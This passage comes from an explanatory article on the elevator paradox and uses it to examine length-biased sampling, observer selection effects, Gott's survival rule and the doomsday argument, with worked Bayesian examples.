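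The larger reversals would be hard to observe. With five elevators, each upward pass comes only 24 seconds before the next downward one, so a passenger holding a door could reverse their order. The result for two elevators is much less sensitive to timing, because any interval between two and six minutes gives the same 2/3. The loose spacing in Tarama and Tanida's simulation might therefore be good enough for that result.

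Spacing matters more for the wait. With three elevators, Gamow waits an average of 6 minutes for one going up if they move in lockstep, 3 if they are independent and 2 if they are evenly spaced.

### Counts from real buildings

Nobody seems to have published a count of first arrivals from a real building, apart from Gamow and Stern's own figures. All the synchronisation results above come from simulations. Tarama and Tanida say their method would also work on data from real elevators.

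In a seven-floor building with two elevators that kept running, someone on floor 2 could test how the elevators move relative to each other by visiting at random times and recording the direction of the first one to arrive. About 65 visits would usually be enough to distinguish lockstep from independence. Distinguishing independence from even spacing would take about 260, because the chances that the first elevator is going down, 13/18 and 2/3, are less than six percentage points apart.

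Barney cites observations of response times, not directions. In older systems, elevators answered many calls almost immediately but left a few people waiting a very long time. Independent elevators would produce roughly that pattern, whereas with ideal, evenly spaced elevators nobody would wait longer than the interval between one elevator and the next. The pattern is weak evidence against even spacing in those buildings, because changes in traffic during the day could also explain the longest waits.

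## Is it an analogy for observer selection?

Gamow's record could have been accurate for every visit and still misled anyone who ignored how he collected it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a simpler case of the same problem in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and concludes that the pond has no small ones. But the net lets small fish escape, so the catch is a sample of only the larger fish, which Bostrom calls a selection effect.

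An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence depends on an observer being suitably placed to collect it. For example, anyone who asks how easily intelligent life evolves must come from a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Bostrom points out that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth therefore fits the view that it evolves easily on similar planets no better than the view that it rarely does, provided that it was likely to evolve somewhere.

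The literature on observer selection effects appears not to mention the elevator paradox, so the comparison here starts from the definitions. On a strict reading, Gamow's five-in-six result is an ordinary selection effect. A camera on floor 2 that switched on at random moments and off after one elevator passed would give the same result with nobody there. The closest published comparison, in Burock's *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025), concerns the waiting-time paradox at bus stops. Burock argues that length-biased sampling needs no human observers, since a computer program that checks another process at random times is subject to the same bias.

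### Testing the factory on the roof

The method of correcting for the bias does apply to observer selection. Suppose someone takes the joke about the roof seriously and hypothesizes that workers build elevators on the roof and scrap them in the basement. Every elevator that passes floor 2 would then be going down. The rival hypothesis is that there is a single ideal elevator. Gamow visits the doors ten times, at unrelated moments, and the first elevator to arrive is going down every time.

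If the factory exists, the probability of this result is 1. With an ordinary elevator it is (5/6)^10, or about 0.16. The ten visits therefore favour the factory by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6. By Bayes' theorem, Gamow should multiply his earlier odds on the factory by that factor. If he began at 1,000 to 1 against the factory, he should now be at about 160 to 1 against.

An observer who wrongly assumed that an ordinary elevator has a 50% chance of coming down first would calculate a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Starting from the same odds, the observer would conclude that the factory is slightly more likely than not.

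The same ten arrivals would have a different weight elsewhere in the building, or with more elevators:

| Observer's position | Chance of down on each visit, without a factory | Factor in favour of the factory after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Floor 2, one elevator | 5/6 | 6 |
| Floor 2, two independent elevators | 13/18 | 26 |
| Floor 4, one elevator | 1/2 | 1,024 |
| Floor 6, one elevator | 1/6 | about 60 million |

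The figure of 1,024 would be right for someone on floor 4, in the middle of the building, but Gamow would be wrong to use it for observations made on floor 2. Each likelihood has to account for how he made the observations as well as where. If he had stayed at the doors and seen ten downward passes in a row, he could have ruled out a single ideal elevator, because its directions alternate.

The selection effect weakens Gamow's evidence for the factory hypothesis but doesn't eliminate it. Each downward arrival multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 1.2 instead of 2, and a single upward arrival refutes it. With an ordinary elevator, he would need six visits on average to see an upward arrival.

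In Bostrom's example, more observations of the same kind don't help. He imagines asking every intelligent species in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They would all say yes whether such life was common or rare, so the answers would favour neither view unless the person asking knew how many species had replied or had some similar information.

### People on every floor

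Gamow and his colleagues are in the building regardless of what the elevators do. A closer parallel with life on Earth would be a tower with no stairs, where elevators serve only some of the upper floors. Everyone on an upper floor would report that an elevator stops there. Their reports could not be used to work out what share of the upper floors had elevator service, no matter how many people answered.

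The randomness of Gamow's arrival also has a physical basis. His work determines when he leaves his office, regardless of the elevator's position. Many arguments about observers treat a person as a random draw from some group, although no physical process selected that person. In a passage that Burock quotes, Bostrom acknowledges that such cases have "no physical randomization mechanism" such as drawing a ball from an urn.

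Burock considers this missing mechanism the real difficulty and doesn't think it is specific to observers. Suppose someone is holding a green ball that came from either a group of three or a group of 5,000. Most people would bet on the larger group. But if the group had been chosen by a coin toss before a ball was taken from it, the two groups would be equally likely. Without knowing how the ball was selected, the holder can't tell which calculation applies.

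Finally, Gamow can check for the bias by logging every pass for a day or by telephoning Stern to compare records. The equivalent check for planets is difficult but possible in principle, since astronomers can study planets where nobody lives. Another of Bostrom's examples is the suggestion that the universe has many regions with different physical constants and that observers exist only in the few that permit life. Checking for bias in that case is harder still, because nobody could get records from the other regions.

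### The slower lane

A case from road traffic is closer to the elevator. Drivers on congested roads often think that the next lane is moving faster. In a 1999 paper in *Nature*, Donald Redelmeier, a professor of medicine, and the statistician Robert Tibshirani argued that this can be an illusion. Their explanation, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Lane-Hoppers Alert*, is that cars spread out when they move quickly and bunch up when they slow down. A driver therefore passes a slow group in a moment, but when the driver's own lane slows, the same cars go by one at a time.

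Redelmeier and Tibshirani simulated two congested lanes with the same average speed and no lane changes. In a typical ten minutes, a driver passed about 46 cars and was overtaken by about as many. But the driver was passing other cars in only 33 of the 600 one-second intervals, and being overtaken in 43.

They also filmed real traffic from a moving car and selected four minutes in which the next lane was slightly slower overall. They showed the clip to 120 driving students, and 70 per cent judged the next lane to be faster. About 65 per cent said they would have changed lanes if it was safe.

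Bostrom, in *Why cars in the next lane do go faster*, replied that drivers who think the next lane is faster are usually right. A slow lane tends to hold more cars, so at any moment most drivers are in it. If a stretch of road has 60 cars in the slow lane and 40 in the fast lane, a randomly picked driver has a 60 per cent chance of being in the slow lane.

Bostrom's explanation depends on how many observers are in each lane. If both lanes were equally full, a driver picked at random would be equally likely to be in either. Gamow's bias depends only on when he arrives, so moving half the staff from floor 2 to floor 6 wouldn't change what he sees.

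Redelmeier and Tibshirani's explanation is the better match for the elevator. Their simulated car passes as many cars as overtake it, just as the elevator passes floor 2 equally often in each direction, but the two kinds of event take up unequal amounts of time. A driver who glanced sideways during a random one of those 76 seconds would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing another car overtake.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the simulation, the next lane is moving faster at more than half of the moments when there is something to notice, but drivers in it do not arrive sooner on average. A driver can therefore correctly notice that the next lane is moving faster and still be wrong to conclude that it is faster overall.

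Redelmeier and Tibshirani advised drivers to resist small temptations to change lanes, whereas Bostrom argued that changing is beneficial on average, before counting the effort and risk. His argument requires the next lane to stay faster for long enough after the change. He says it usually is faster over the next couple of miles, but offers no measurements.

### Gott's random visit to the Berlin Wall

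The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott based a method of prediction on the randomness of a visitor's arrival. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes Gott's account of a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott saw nothing special about the date, so there was a 50 per cent chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case the Wall would stand for a further one-third to three times its present age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

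Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993. Its general form states that something has a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting for at least another Y times its current age. Gott applied the rule to Stonehenge, Broadway plays and the human species. It gives humans a 95 per cent chance of surviving for between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

The elevator timetable shows why this is plausible and where it fails. When Gamow walks up to the doors, he is equally likely to be at any point in the gap between two passes, whichever gap it is. He therefore has an even chance of waiting longer than the time since the last pass, and Gott's rule is correct at this stage.

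Suppose a colleague tells him that the elevator passed eight minutes ago. No gap on floor 2 is longer than ten minutes, so the elevator must arrive within two minutes, and it will be going down. The rule, however, still gives an even chance of waiting at least eight more minutes.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes this objection in general terms. The rule holds when something is known to be in progress but its age is unknown. Once the age is known, a prediction has to use whatever was already known about likely durations, excluding any shorter than the current age.

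If the colleague says instead that the elevator passed one minute ago, Gamow is equally likely to be in either gap, so the chance that the next pass is downward is 1/2, not 5/6. A random arrival is five times as likely to fall in the ten-minute gap as in the two-minute gap, but the first two minutes make up only a fifth of the longer gap and all of the shorter one, so the length bias cancels out. Caves shows that the same cancellation happens for any set of durations when all starting times are equally likely.

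Bostrom also objects that Gott ignores prior information. Someone who knew that terrorists would blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to predict its future from its age. Gott had already answered a similar criticism in *Nature* by defending a standard prior for cases where one knows nothing about how long something might last. Caves uses a different prior but accepts Gott's rule for such cases. For most of Gott's examples, though, people know something about how long such things last.

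To test Gott's confidence in the rule, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in the University of New Mexico physics department. Six were over ten years old. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Physics World reported that he considered the bet biased. By June 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

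Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. His objection is partly fair, because Caves had picked the dogs for which the rule was least plausible. But Gott knew the age of the Berlin Wall and used it to make his prediction. If the rule applies only when the age is unknown, it can't predict how many years anything has left.

### Forgetting the floor

Gamow always knew which floor he was on. Now suppose that someone wakes up beside the elevator doors, knowing that the building has seven floors and one ideal elevator, but not which of floors 2 to 6 this is. If each floor has a prior probability of 1/5, the first elevator is equally likely to be going up or down. If it is going down, the probability of floor 2 rises to

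(5/6)/(5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6) = 1/3.

The expectation of 1/2 that misled the observer on floor 2 is correct here, but only for the first observation. After ten downward arrivals at unrelated moments, the probability that the person is on floor 2 is about 90 per cent. Those ten arrivals favour the factory on the roof by a factor of about 28, not 1,024, because the person should increasingly suspect that this is a low floor, where downward arrivals are common.

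The equal priors are harder to justify if the floors hold different numbers of people. Suppose 60 people work on floor 6 and 10 on each of floors 2 to 5. The table compares giving every floor the same prior with giving every person the same prior.

| Floor | People | After a downward arrival, equal prior for each floor | After a downward arrival, equal prior for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 33% | 25% |
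| 3 | 10 | 27% | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 20% | 15% |
| 5 | 10 | 13% | 10% |
| 6 | 60 | 7% | 30% |

After the same downward arrival, the most likely floor is 2 by one method and 6 by the other. The choice between methods is easy if the person knows how they came to be on their floor. They should treat the floors equally if they drew a floor number from a hat and went there. If they work in the building but have forgotten on which floor, they should start by weighting each floor by its headcount, unless they remember something that makes one floor more likely.

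A 2004 mailing-list exchange was about the same distinction. Stathis Papaioannou imagined tossing a coin to choose between two dark rooms, one holding 1,000 people and the other ten. The coin makes the rooms equally likely, however many people are in each. Finney (2004), in *RE: Observation selection effects*, replied that people are typical of the room they are in only if they got there the same way as everyone else. *How to Select Observers* (2020) similarly distinguishes being a member of a group from being picked by some other process, and argues that the two can require different probabilities.

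Bostrom proposes the self-sampling assumption for cases where nothing is known about the process. Under this assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from their reference class, which is a set of observers or moments of observation. If the class contains everyone who works on floors 2 to 6, the prior for floor 6 is 60 per cent.

But other classes are possible. Suppose the people on floor 6 each take the elevator once a day, while everyone else takes it six times. Each floor then has 60 waits a day. Someone who reasons as if this wait were a random one from the whole building assigns equal priors to the five floors, and a downward arrival again makes floor 2 the most likely. If the class includes only people who have forgotten their floor, it may have just one member, and then the headcount doesn't help.

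Counting waits instead of people is close to a later version of Bostrom's principle, which Ćirković states in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* in terms of observer-moments, or brief stretches of an observer's experience. This changes the unit to count, but people still have to decide which moments belong in the reference class. According to Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Bostrom believes this choice may always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior.

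In the building, a record of how the person reached the floor could settle the matter. No such record exists for the doomsday argument, which uses the self-sampling assumption to predict how long humanity will last. In Bostrom's illustration, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and other evidence gives the smaller total a probability of only 5 per cent. About 60 billion people have been born so far. If the reference class is all humans, past and future, being born this early is a thousand times as likely with the smaller total, so the probability of that total rises to about 98 per cent. It stays at 5 per cent if the class includes only people born so far. Bostrom thinks the argument fails, but not for most of the reasons its critics have given.
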